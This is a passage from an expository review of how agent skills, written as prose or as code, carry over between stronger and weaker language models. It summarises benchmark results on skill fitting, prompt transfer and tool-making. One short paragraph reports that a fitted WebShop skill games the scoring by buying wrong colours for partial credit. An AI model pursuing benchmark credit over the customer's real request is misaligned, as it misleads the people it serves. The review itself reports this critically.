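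The spreadsheet results give a rough idea of how large a gap between models can remain after a skill is adapted for the weaker one. With the skill adapted for GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 passed 153 of 200 tasks and GPT-4.1 mini passed 97. If they attempted the same tasks, GPT-5.4 passed at least 56 that GPT-4.1 mini failed with identical instructions. Some of these failures may be due to bad luck or to steps the skill still leaves unsaid, and the rest are the most likely to reflect missing ability.

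Each repair also makes the skill longer. In the version adapted for GPT-5.4 mini, the instruction to modify the workbook grew from one short line to several hundred words, with separate rules for merged cells, calendars and summary tables. A weaker model might fail to follow so many rules.

The adapted skills did carry over to a related test in which agents answered questions about tables by writing into a spreadsheet cell. GPT-4.1 mini improved from 44.4% with the original skill to 69.2% with the adapted one, and GPT-5.4 mini from 75.6% to 77.6%. Lan and colleagues give no scores without a skill for this test, so part of GPT-4.1 mini's gain may again come from removing harm that the original skill caused.

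Skill Transfer is a preprint, and no independent team has yet published a replication. The method also can't diagnose a task that the strong model never solves, because there is no successful run to compare with. A recording of a human expert doing the task might work instead, but Lan and colleagues didn't try this.

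## Wording and detail that suit one model and not another

GPT-4.1 mini nearly doubled its spreadsheet score when Lan and colleagues made its skill longer and more explicit, which might suggest that weak models need more detail. But a model that still fails with a detailed skill isn't necessarily below the capability floor, because the same advice might work for it if written differently.

### The same advice at three levels of detail

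Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, gave four Qwen3 models, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the same skill library written at three levels of detail. The models used it to play ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. The concise skill for heating food is "Open microwave, put object in, heat it." The moderate version also states when to do this. The detailed version lists six exact commands in order and warns against two common mistakes, so it adds some information as well as words.

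| Chores completed | No skill | Concise | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 16.4% | **20.0%** | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | **32.1%** | 27.9% | 25.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 36.8% | 42.1% | **47.5%** |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 40.7% | 41.4% | **42.9%** |

Some of these differences mean little. The percentages are consistent with sets of 140 tasks, so the 4B model completed only four more tasks with its best version than with no skill. The 32B model did about equally well with all three versions. The results by type of chore imply that the concise and detailed versions were tested on a different mix of tasks from the other two conditions, although adjusting for this changes the totals by less than a point (own calculation). The contrast between the 8B and 14B models is too large to be chance, since the detailed skills lowered one model's score by 15.0 points and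 raised the other's by 9.6.

More detail didn't help the smaller models in these tests. In a repeat with Gemma3 models, the 4B model completed 12.1% of chores with concise skills and none with detailed ones, while the 27B model did best with the detailed version. But weaker models don't always do better with less detail. Gemma3-12B did about equally well with the concise and detailed versions and worse with the moderate one, and GPT-4.1 mini improved with a more explicit skill.

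The 8B model's results by type of chore suggest why neither rule holds. With the moderate skills, its success at picking up an object and putting it somewhere fell from 54.3% to 17.1%, but its success at heating rose from 6.2% to 31.2% and at cleaning from 29.6% to 40.7%. Yu and colleagues read the runs and found that the model often solved chores by a short, direct route when it had no skill, but explored and deliberated more than it needed to when it had one. An added instruction helps when it prevents a mistake the model was making and does harm when it replaces a method that worked, and the number of parameters doesn't show which will happen.

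### Fitting a library to each model

Yu and colleagues' remedy, MASA, searches for better skill text. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rewrites the current skills using a record of the weak model's failed runs and a short description of that model, including its observed weaknesses.

The search has two stages. The first improves general advice, such as how to explore a room, over at most ten rounds. A new version replaces the old one only if the weak model scores higher with it on training tasks. The score is success minus a penalty for steps that change nothing in the game.

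The second stage improves the instructions for each type of chore separately. It doesn't always rewrite the version with the best average, because a version with few trials may simply have been unlucky. Instead, it chooses by

average score + 1.4 × √(ln N / n)

where n is how often the search has tried a version, including later rewrites of it, and N is the same count for the version it came from. The second term is larger for versions with few trials, so they get another chance.

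| Chores completed | No skill | Original skills | Rewritten once, without trials | Fitted by MASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 20.0% | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 25.0% | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 42.1% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 65.7% |

With its fitted library, the 8B model completed 57.9% of chores, compared with 41.4% for the 32B model with the original skills and 36.4% with none. By the definition of substitution, the fitted skills fully made up for the difference in size. A tester who had only the first two columns might have concluded that the 8B model was below the floor for these skills.

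The larger models gained from fitting too, and the gain over using no skills grew with model size. The fitted libraries added 14.3 points for the 4B model, 25.8 for the 8B, 26.4 for the 14B and 29.3 for the 32B. The gap between the 4B and 32B models widened from 19.3 points without skills to 34.3 when each had its own library. Yu and colleagues suspect that the 4B model gained less because of its own limits. Compared with the original skills, though, the 8B model gained the most (32.9 points), because those skills had lowered its score.

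### How much of the gain is fit

The fitted text had an advantage besides suiting its model, because it came from a search that used thousands of games. For each of the six types of chore, the search ran ten rounds and tested each new version on 100 games, which makes about 6,000 games per model before counting the first stage (own calculation). Yu and colleagues ran the search on training tasks and reported scores on separate ones, so the libraries didn't contain the answers, but they could still contain lessons about ALFWorld that would help any model.

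The column for a single rewrite roughly shows what rewording alone can do. DeepSeek had a description of the target model but no trials, and its rewrites beat the original skills by 7.1 points for the 4B model and by 2.1 to 3.6 for the others. For the three larger models, most of the improvement came only with the search. A tester could find out how much of that improvement comes from fitting the skills to the particular model by running each model with a library fitted to another.

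Yu and colleagues also trained a small model on the results of the searches so that it could rewrite a skill in one pass. On three types of task left out of its training, its rewrites beat DeepSeek's single rewrites by 7.4 to 13.2 points for the three larger models. The small model did worse without the description of the model it was writing for.

The fitted skills for WebShop, an online shopping test, also differ in substance as well as phrasing. When a product doesn't come in exactly the right colour, the instruction in the 4B model's skill is to leave the page, because that model used to guess at similar colours. The 8B model used to reject products too easily, so the instruction in its skill is to buy the closest match. The 32B model's skill contains a procedure for comparing colour names such as "d01green" with the request.

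A long search can also fit a skill to the scoring rules of its environment. The 8B model's instruction allows buying the wrong colour because a close match earns partial credit. This helps an agent score points in WebShop but would be poor advice when shopping for a real customer.

### A habit that looked like a lack of ability

WebShop is the clearest case in which fitting the skills to the model removed an apparent floor. Without skills, the 4B model succeeded in 23.0% of WebShop tasks, while the three larger models succeeded in between 2.8% and 6.6%. The original skills barely changed these rates, and the 14B model's rate fell from 2.8% to 1.6%.

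The larger models were using up their limited steps on deliberation. The 14B model wrote long reasoning before its action in 97% of steps, while the 4B model never did. With fitted skills, the 14B model reached 29.2% and the 32B model 34.6%. The general skills mattered most. When Yu and colleagues replaced the fitted general skills with DeepSeek's single rewrite of them, the 14B model dropped back to 10.2%.

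Fitting doesn't always matter this much. On seven sets of questions that agents answered by searching the web, the fitted libraries beat the original skills by an average of only 0.5 to 2.8 points, depending on the model.

### Moving a prompt from one model to another

Researchers have studied the same problem with prompts, which are easier to compare because the model usually answers in one step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, define the loss from moving a prompt as

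A(target, source's best prompt) − A(target, target's own best prompt)

where A is accuracy, the source is the model for which someone tuned the prompt, and the target is the model that now has to use it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.7% with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.5% with its own, a loss of 10.8 points. In the other direction, GPT-5 lost only 2.4 points with Llama's prompt.

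Wang and colleagues report that Llama also scored 68.7% with a default prompt, so its loss may reflect a missed improvement rather than harm from GPT-5's prompt. They also found large losses within model families when they moved prompts between sizes of Llama or Qwen3, up to 50% to 70% of the original accuracy on a harder programming test.

As a remedy, they tune a prompt for each model on 54 practice tasks, have GPT-5 summarise how the paired prompts differ, and use that summary to adapt prompts for new tasks. This raised Llama's score on HumanEval from 68.7% to 79.9% without a new prompt search on that test. The method was less reliable in a system of four cooperating agents. When Llama took over only the planning, the adapted prompt lowered the system's score from 92.1% to 87.2%.

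In a study of newer models, moving a prompt from one model to another helped more often than it hurt. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tuned prompts for solving chess puzzles and then tried them on other models. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised the score, 16 lowered it and two changed nothing. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven others worse. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a weak model that only picks from a list of legal moves, helped all seven others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, a higher score than any method had reached by tuning a prompt for DeepSeek directly.

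So a prompt's gain on one model is a poor guide to its value on others, and the average effect depends on the task. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a similar exchange among 11 models lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference by 1.4% on average. Shortening a prompt can also make it less portable. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts to the minimum that a given model needed, and the one made for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of five other models. An author who trims a skill until it only just works on a strong model runs the same risk that it will fail on others.

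Prompts can also substitute for ability in one model and only amplify it in another. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a prompt-writing system tuned on Gemini 2.5 Flash raised that model's score on a bracket-matching task to 91%, above the 72.5% that the larger Pro model scored without help. The same system added 7.5 points to Pro's score and 5.0 to that of the smaller Flash-Lite, which reached only 47.5%. The results cover one task and one family of models.

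### Whether newer models care less about format

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changing only spacing, separators and capital letters could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points, a result that *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reviews alongside later work. A comparison of plain text, Markdown and two data formats then found that GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, but still affected by it. According to *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), Sclar and colleagues also found that a format's success on one model was only weakly related to its success on another.

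Part of that sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts. Under the usual automatic scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts. When another model judged whether each answer was right, whatever its form, the standard deviation fell from 28 percentage points to about half a point. Human graders agreed closely with the judge. Even so, on about a quarter of the questions they checked, at least one of the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was correct.

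For an agent with a skill, though, the format of the answer is often part of the task. A file with correct totals doesn't help an office if its accounting program can't read it.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models six multiple-choice tests. The table shows how many points each model lost on average from the worst change of each kind.

| Model | Typos and other damaged words | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
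|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray characters barely changed the two commercial models' scores but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by more than 20 points. Typos lowered every model's score. Paraphrasing, the change most like rewording a skill, lowered scores by about a point or less for every model except GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer, so careless human rewording could lower scores more.

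Newer models are therefore less sensitive to decoration and phrasing than the early results suggested, but other features of a prompt can still make them perform much worse. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell if contract clauses included a promise not to sue. The model got 83 of 154 right when the prompt included solved examples and 143 right without them. Judged by the first score alone, one of the stronger models of 2026 would seem barely able to do the task.

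If synonyms rarely matter but examples, output format and level of detail often do, an author adapting a skill to another model should start with those three. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* supports this order. In a test on about 128,000 labelled examples, instructions about meaning carried over reliably between models, while provider-specific formatting and rules for output structure needed changes.

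### Before calling it a floor

If the office worker's small model repairs no more workbooks with the spreadsheet skill than without it, the company should have a person or a stronger model read the failed runs and rewrite the skill before giving up on the model. The company should try at least one shorter version and one more explicit version, since it can't tell from the model's size which the model needs. If the model already repairs simple totals without help, the new version should leave that method alone and cover only the cases the model gets wrong.

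The company then needs workbooks that weren't used in the rewriting, because choosing the best of several versions makes the winner look better than it is. If ten versions all have a true success rate of 40% and each runs on 20 workbooks, the best of them will score about 57% on average by luck alone (own calculation). The company should run the model on the fresh workbooks several times, both with the chosen version and with no skill. It has good reason to say that the model is below the floor for that skill only if the chosen version still brings no dependable gain on those workbooks.

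## Code written by a strong model and run by a weak one

The model has to carry out the steps of a prose skill itself, no matter how the skill is worded. If it keeps making mistakes in certain steps, the skill's author can move those steps into a program.

### One call in place of twenty comparisons

With a code skill, the model still has to do four things: recognise that the skill applies, choose the right function, fill in its inputs and use the result.

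Suppose two people, A and B, want a one-hour meeting. A is free at 8:30–9:30, 11:00–11:30, 13:30–14:30 and 16:00–17:00. B is free at 8:00–9:00, 9:30–10:30, 11:00–11:30, 14:00–15:30 and 17:00–18:00. A prose skill for finding the earliest slot could read:

1. Take A's first free period and B's first free period.
2. Note the later of the two start times and the earlier of the two end times.
3. If the time between them is at least the length of the meeting, answer with the later start time and stop.
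4. Otherwise repeat with B's next period. After B's last period, move to A's next one and start again with B's first.
5. If no pair is left, answer that no slot works.

A has four periods and B has five, so the model may have to check 20 pairs. Three pairs overlap, each for only 30 minutes, so no slot works. At 99% accuracy per pair, the model would check all 20 correctly 82% of the time.

With a code skill, the model writes a single call:

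```
find_earliest_time_slot(
    [("08:30", "09:30"), ("11:00", "11:30"), ("13:30", "14:30"),
     ("16:00", "17:00")],
    [("08:00", "09:00"), ("09:30", "10:30"), ("11:00", "11:30"),
     ("14:00", "15:30"), ("17:00", "18:00")],
    60)
```

The function goes through the pairs and returns the first start time that satisfies

min(end of A, end of B) − max(start of A, start of B) ≥ length of the meeting

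Here it returns nothing, and the model only has to report that no slot works.

The model can still call the function incorrectly. The last input is in minutes, so the model has to turn "1-hour" into 60. If it wrote 1 instead, the function would look for a one-minute meeting and return 8:30. The user would get a plausible but wrong answer, and the model would receive no error message.

### GPT-4 as the author and GPT-3.5 as the user

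The function comes from an early and influential experiment in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 wrote functions for the much cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo to use. For each of six tasks, GPT-4 wrote a Python function from three solved questions, then tested it by turning three more questions into function calls. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the function, those three calls as examples, and a new question, and had one attempt to write the right call. Each task had 240 test questions.

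The last two columns show how often each model managed to write a function that passed the tests, in five attempts.

| Task | What the function does | GPT-3.5, without → with function | GPT-4, without → with function | Valid functions by GPT-3.5 | Valid functions by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting five objects in order from clues | Tries every order | 66.4% → 79.7% | 88.8% → 86.6% | 0 | 3 |
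| Tracking swapped objects | Replays the swaps | 61.6% → 99.6% | 100% → 100% | 0 | 4 |
| Completing brackets | Closes open brackets in reverse order | 20.4% → 92.2% | 63.6% → 87.5% | 5 | 5 |
| Sorting words | Sorts the list | 59.2% → 98.3% | 90.9% → 99.1% | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | Tries every number | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 5 | 5 |
| Scheduling a meeting | Compares free periods | 18.9% → 100% | 55.6% → 100% | 0 | 3 |
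| Average (own calculation) | | 37.8% → 95.0% | 66.5% → 95.5% | | |

The functions narrowed the gap between the two models from 28.7 points to 0.6. Skills written in prose have often left such gaps unchanged or widened them.

On three of the tasks (ordering, swaps and scheduling), GPT-3.5 failed in all 15 of its attempts to write a valid function, mainly because its functions were too narrow and sometimes worked only on the examples. Yet it used GPT-4's functions well on the same tasks. This is substitution in the strict sense, because the weak model succeeded with a procedure it had repeatedly failed to write on its own. On scheduling, it also did far better than GPT-4 did without the function. On ordering, it closed only 59% of its gap to GPT-4.

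The other three tasks show something different. GPT-3.5 wrote a valid bracket function in every attempt but completed only 20.4% of the sequences when it had to work them out itself. Having a computer carry out the method raised that to 92.2%, and this didn't require a stronger model to write the code. Lawsen's Tower of Hanoi programs showed the same contrast between writing a method and carrying it out.

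The choice of baselines makes some of the gains look larger. In the baselines for scheduling and remainders, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The models also couldn't run code in any of the baselines, so part of the improvement may come from access to Python rather than from GPT-4's particular functions.

Cai and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 examples of GPT-4's written reasoning. With these, GPT-3.5 scored 36.8% on ordering and 63.2% on swaps, compared with 66.4% and 61.6% with human-written examples. The stronger model's reasoning therefore did not replace its code, although a few worked examples differ from a written procedure.

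GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 with the bracket function. It sometimes closed a few brackets itself before passing the sequence to the function, which then returned the wrong ending. The difference is only about 11 questions, but the mistake shows that a capable model can make a code skill fail by doing part of the program's work itself.

### The same function in weaker hands

Cai and colleagues then gave GPT-4's functions to older models from the GPT-3 series. Of the four original GPT-3 models in the table, davinci is the largest and ada is the smallest. The table's text-davinci-002 is a later version of davinci.

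| Task | What the model has to fill in | GPT-3.5 Turbo | text-davinci-002 | davinci | curie | babbage | ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders | A few numbers | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 93.1% | 75.0% | 66.0% |
| Scheduling | Two lists of times and a length in minutes | 100% | 100% | 62.9% | 59.1% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Swaps | Starting positions and a list of swaps | 99.6% | 100% | 62.1% | 20.7% | 16.4% | 5.2% |
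| Sorting | A list of words | 98.3% | 60.8% | 26.6% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| Brackets | The exact sequence | 92.2% | 35.8% | 16.4% | 18.1% | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| Ordering | Each clue, rewritten as code | 79.7% | 58.2% | 11.6% | 6.5% | 11.6% | 3.0% |

The program works equally well for every model, so the differences within a row come from how well the model writes the call. With the remainder function, ada, a tiny model, got two thirds of the questions right. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 could answer any of these without the function, so ada was almost certainly above the floor for this skill. It got no scheduling questions right with the scheduling function, and it scored 3.0% on ordering, where guessing among the five options would score 20%, so it was below the floor for both of those skills.

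How hard it is to turn the question into inputs explains much of this. A typical remainder question is about a basket of durians that leaves 17 over when divided among 41 penguins, 42 over among 107 dinosaurs, and so on. The model only has to copy seven numbers and put each in the right place, one as the upper limit, three as divisors and three as remainders. In the ordering task, it has to translate. The clue "the green book is the second from the right" becomes

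`order.index("green") == len(order) - 2`

because Python counts positions from zero. The function spares the model a search through 120 possible orders, but the model still has to understand every clue and express it exactly. That is probably why even GPT-4 gained nothing from the function.

Sorting fits this explanation less well, because the model only has to copy a list of words, yet davinci scored 26.6%. Copying errors probably build up over long lists. One of the example questions has 14 words, and a model that copies each word correctly 91% of the time will get the whole list right only about 27% of the time. Moving the procedure into code removes the errors that build up over its steps, but errors can still build up over a long input. Cai and colleagues don't break down the failed calls by cause, so this is unconfirmed.

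The models behind these results are now obsolete. Ada, babbage, curie and davinci had no training in following instructions and could only imitate the examples in the prompt. Cai and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions did worse, but developers now routinely train even very small models to call functions.

### A model with 350 million parameters

In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to write functions and call them. Training rewarded the model when a function it wrote from four easy examples also produced correct answers to harder questions. They then gave the model's functions to LFM2.5-350M, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

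On ten kinds of puzzle that the author model had not trained on, the small model's score rose from 11.6% to 42.9%. These puzzles include calendar arithmetic, simple equations, groups of anagrams and syllogisms, and a program can check all the answers. The score depended heavily on which model wrote the functions. The small model reached only 23.4% with functions from the 4B author model before its training, but 41.5% with functions from an untrained 30B model. For the kinds of puzzle used in training, the paper gives two different scores (38.9% in a table and 21.1% in the text), so the result on new puzzles is safer to use.

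The gain is large, but it doesn't fully substitute for a bigger model. The untrained 4B model scored 55.7% on these puzzles by reasoning without any tools, so the functions closed 71% of the small model's gap to it (own calculation). Stronger users also got much more out of functions from the same author:

| Model calling the functions | New kinds of puzzle | Questions about large tables | Questions about images |
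|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-350M, no functions | 11.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| LFM2.5-350M | 42.9% | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 74.5% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| The trained 4B model itself | 79.9% | 40.4% | 42.6% |

The tables had hundreds or thousands of rows, some of them decoys with names close to the right one. The small model gained almost nothing on these questions, possibly because every function had to take the text of the question as its only input. In the table test that text includes the whole table, so the model would have to copy out hundreds of rows to make the call. But copying can't explain why the small model also failed on images, since the program loads the image itself and the questions are short. Tam and colleagues don't explain that failure.

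The single input also affects how we should interpret the gain on puzzles. The model doesn't have to pick out numbers or translate clues, because the function extracts them from the question. This removes most of the third job, filling in the inputs, and so lowers the floor. But the function then has to handle every wording of a question. A function written for "divide equally among 41 penguins" might fail on a question that states the same facts differently.

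### Household chores and websites

The puzzles need only a call or two, but an agent usually has to take many actions in a row. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds code skills for such multi-step tasks from GPT-4o's successful runs. It rewrites each run as a program, cuts the program into parts that each achieve one subgoal, and groups similar parts from different runs. It then writes one function for each group, tests the functions on separate tasks, and discards any that still fail after several revisions.

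For the chores in ALFWorld, this produced a library of five functions. The most widely used one takes a list of places and the name of an object. It goes to each place in turn, opens it if it is closed, and stops when it finds the object. For WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites modelled on real ones, the library had 20 functions. One of them fills in and submits a new post on a discussion site.

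Guo and colleagues gave the same libraries to six models and tested them on tasks that had played no part in building the libraries.

| Model | ALFWorld, without → with library | Gain in points | WebArena, without → with library | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2% → 91.0% | 29.8 | 10.1% → 18.7% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% → 98.5% | 44.0 | 21.2% → 23.9% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.6% → 94.8% | 23.2 | 18.0% → 18.0% | 0.0 |
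| GPT-4o | 96.3% → 99.3% | 3.0 | 23.9% → 29.1% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.8% → 98.5% | 6.7 | 32.5% → 33.7% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 chat | 91.0% → 98.5% | 7.5 | 32.5% → 37.0% | 4.5 |

On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B with the library completed three more of the 134 tasks than GPT-4o without it, although GPT-4o had supplied the runs and written the code. The margin is so small that the two are best treated as equal. Qwen3.5-9B had been 41.8 points behind without the library, so the library made up the whole difference. GPT-4o had little room to improve, so the gap had to shrink once the weaker models did well.

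On WebArena, the library helped much less. GPT-4o mini gained nothing, and Qwen3.5-4B with the library still did worse than Qwen3.5-9B without it. The paper's summary puts more weight on relative gains, which make the 4B model's improvement on WebArena (85.3%, or 8.6 points) look larger than the 9B model's on ALFWorld (80.8%, or 44.0 points).

The difference between the two tests probably depends on how much of the work the functions did. GPT-4o took an average of 3.2 turns per household chore and called a function in 2.6 of them. Each call replaced 5.6 actions on average and up to 33. On websites, the model called a function in only 1.0 of 5.1 turns, so it had to do most of the task itself.

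Calls also failed more often on websites than in ALFWorld (21.5% against none), even with GPT-4o as the caller. The function for posting looks for buttons with labels such as "Submit" and "Create submission". If it can't find one, it stops and returns the reason. Using the result, which is simple when the function succeeds, can then be the hardest of the four jobs. The model has to work out what to do from a half-completed form, and a weak model may well be unable to.

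Guo and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a prose version of the ALFWorld skills, and it scored 97.0%. They didn't report how weaker models did with the prose version.

If the code covers the whole task, the model may have almost nothing to add. For example, *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested three finished robot skills, for jobs such as stacking bowls, on 50 new arrangements of objects each. The programs succeeded 148 times out of 150 without a model, and 147 times when a cheap DeepSeek model called them after reading only the SKILL.md file. A company with such a skill can choose the model that calls it by price, but the skill's success rate is not evidence of what that model can do.

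### Choosing and combining functions

In the main experiment by Cai and colleagues, GPT-3.5 always received the right function, so it didn't have to do the first two jobs. In separate tests of those jobs, it matched questions to the six tasks correctly about 95% of the time, and when it also had to notice when no existing function fitted, it decided correctly about 96% of the time. But the six tasks are easy to tell apart, since they cover subjects as different as brackets and meetings.

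Choosing the right function is harder when functions overlap. In one variant of their experiment, Guo and colleagues made functions from single runs without grouping similar ones. This gave GPT-4o a library of 43 functions, many of them slightly different versions of the same routine. Its success rate on ALFWorld was 53.0% with this library, compared with 96.3% with no library. They attribute the drop to calls to the wrong version and to long attempts to solve tasks without the functions.

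A model may also detect that it needs a function and still not call it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to test whether a model had detected the need for a tool. In most cases where need and action didn't match, the mismatch arose between detecting the need and acting on it. A harness that calls the function itself would fix that, but a better description of the skill might not.

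Some tasks also require a model to combine functions. *AgentFloor* (2026) points out that tool benchmarks with a single call don't test how one step depends on the result of another. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) suggests that the floor can be considerably higher when a model has to combine functions itself. Agents had to write programs in obscure languages such as Brainfuck. They received a library of general helper functions, taken mainly from Claude Opus 4.6's runs, for jobs such as printing a decimal number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini improved sharply, but Claude Haiku 4.5's results stayed low. Haiku is far more capable than the GPT-3 models that could use the remainder function, but here each helper did only a small part of the task.

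### Which tasks suit this approach

Almost all the tasks in these experiments have a fixed procedure and an answer that a program can check. Guo and colleagues say their method does not help with writing or reading comprehension, where success depends on understanding language and there is no routine to run. Their method also needs successful runs to learn from, which may be scarce in fields where even the best models usually fail.

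The inputs are also tidier than in ordinary work. Cai and colleagues generated all their scheduling questions from one template, with free periods in half-hour units between 8:00 and 18:00. GPT-3.5 saw three example function calls, for questions with the same wording, before it wrote its own. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked good data on how people make such requests. In an email, someone might write that she is free after lunch unless her train is late. A model has to turn that into start and end times before it can call the function, and the score of 100% doesn't measure how well GPT-3.5 would do so.

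For the office worker's spreadsheet, a function that corrects totals could take the file, the column, and the first and last rows of the range as inputs. A weak model could still enter row 30 when the data ends at row 31, so the code skill would allow the same mistake that the prose skill was meant to prevent. The author could have the function find both rows itself, so the model only has to supply the file and the column. The function should also stop if the row below the range contains another sales figure, and return a message naming that row. But if someone has typed last year's total underneath the table, the function may include it or stop, and the model will have to recognise that this workbook is an exception.

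## Code or prose for the same procedure

GPT-3.5's large gains from using GPT-4's functions were measured mainly against working without any skill, so they don't show how well good prose instructions would have done. Choosing between code and prose requires testing the same agent with each.

### Text and code skills on the same websites

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on the 812 tasks of WebArena, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One agent had no learned skills. Another used Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that turns successful runs into written workflows and keeps them in the prompt. The third turned its successful runs into Python functions, which it could then call like a click. Both learning agents learned their skills during the test, and a model judged which runs had succeeded.

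| Tasks | No learned skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.7% | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| Shopping | 32.6% | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| Shop administration | 36.8% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Forum | 36.8% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| Software development | 26.1% | 28.9% | 32.2% |
| Maps | 38.5% | 39.4% | 43.1% |
| Several sites at once | 20.8% | 18.8% | 20.8% |

The paper's summary reports that code improved results by 23.5% over no skills and 11.3% over text. These are relative gains, equal to 7.7 and 4.1 points. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on the 4.1 points would be about 4.7 (own calculation), so chance could explain the difference between text and code. But code did better than text in all six groups of tasks, which makes a real advantage more likely.

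### How much of the advantage came from testing

The code skills also went through a test that the text skills did not. The system rewrote the original run so that it called the new function, cut off everything after the last call, and let the agent finish the task from there. Without the cut, the end of the old run would have sent the correct answer even if the function was broken. The system added the function to the library only if the judge still counted the task as solved and every call had changed the page.

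To separate the effect of this test from the effect of calling a function, Wang and colleagues tried four versions on the shopping site.

| Skills | Tested by running them | How the agent used them | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No | Read them in the prompt | 32.6% |
| Programs | Yes | Read them in the prompt | 36.4% |
| Programs rewritten as text | Yes | Read them in the prompt | 39.0% |
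| Programs | Yes | Called them | 40.1% |

An agent that could only read the programs often tried to call them, and the calls failed. Rewriting the same programs as text raised the score by 2.6 points. This tested text closed 6.4 points of the 7.5-point gap between untested text and callable code. The 32.6% for untested text in the first row may be an error, because it matches the score without skills in the main results, where text skills reached 34.8%. If 34.8% is used instead, tested text still closed 4.2 points of a 5.3-point gap.

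The percentages are consistent with a set of 187 tasks, so the last step, from reading tested text to calling tested code, is a difference of two tasks, and the whole 7.5-point gain is 14 tasks. Chance could account for much of either difference. The table also has no row for untested programs. The written workflows often contained redundant steps or mixed two jobs, such as searching for a product and adding it to a wish list, whereas the search function only searched. Some of the apparent gain from testing may therefore come from writing each skill for a single purpose.

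An author who prefers prose can do both of these things by giving each skill one purpose and having an agent try it before publication. However, *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), which describes a system for creating skills, notes that text-only skills are the most common kind and that most of them come without tests.

### Changing both the form and the model

Wang and colleagues used one fairly strong model for this comparison. A weaker model might lose much more when it has to carry out the steps itself. Testing this requires varying both the form of the skill and the model.

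*SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that experiment. Its compiler uses a strong model to list every requirement in a prose skill, with its conditions and exceptions, and to arrange them as a graph of operations. Fixed rules then turn the graph into a program, which controls the order of the steps and calls a model only when a step needs interpretation.

One of their examples is a skill for handling medical data under American privacy law. Before sending patient information to another company, the agent must check that the company has signed the required agreement. In the compiled version, the model still decides whether a document contains patient information. If it does, the program blocks the transfer unless it finds a signed agreement.

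Four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 5, each used 11 compliance skills, with three tasks per skill and three runs per task. Working from the prose, the models met between 26.2% and 54.0% of the requirements on average. With the programs that Opus 5 had compiled, all four met 100%.

The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that controls the order of the steps can't forget one. The score also counts a required judgement as done once the model has made it, even if the judgement is wrong. Results on SkillsBench are more informative, since its scripts check the finished work. Compared with prose, compiled skills raised the average share of checks passed by 34.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 35.7 for GPT-4o, 3.5 for GLM-5.2 and 20.8 for Opus 5. The gap between Llama and Opus therefore shrank by 13.3 points.

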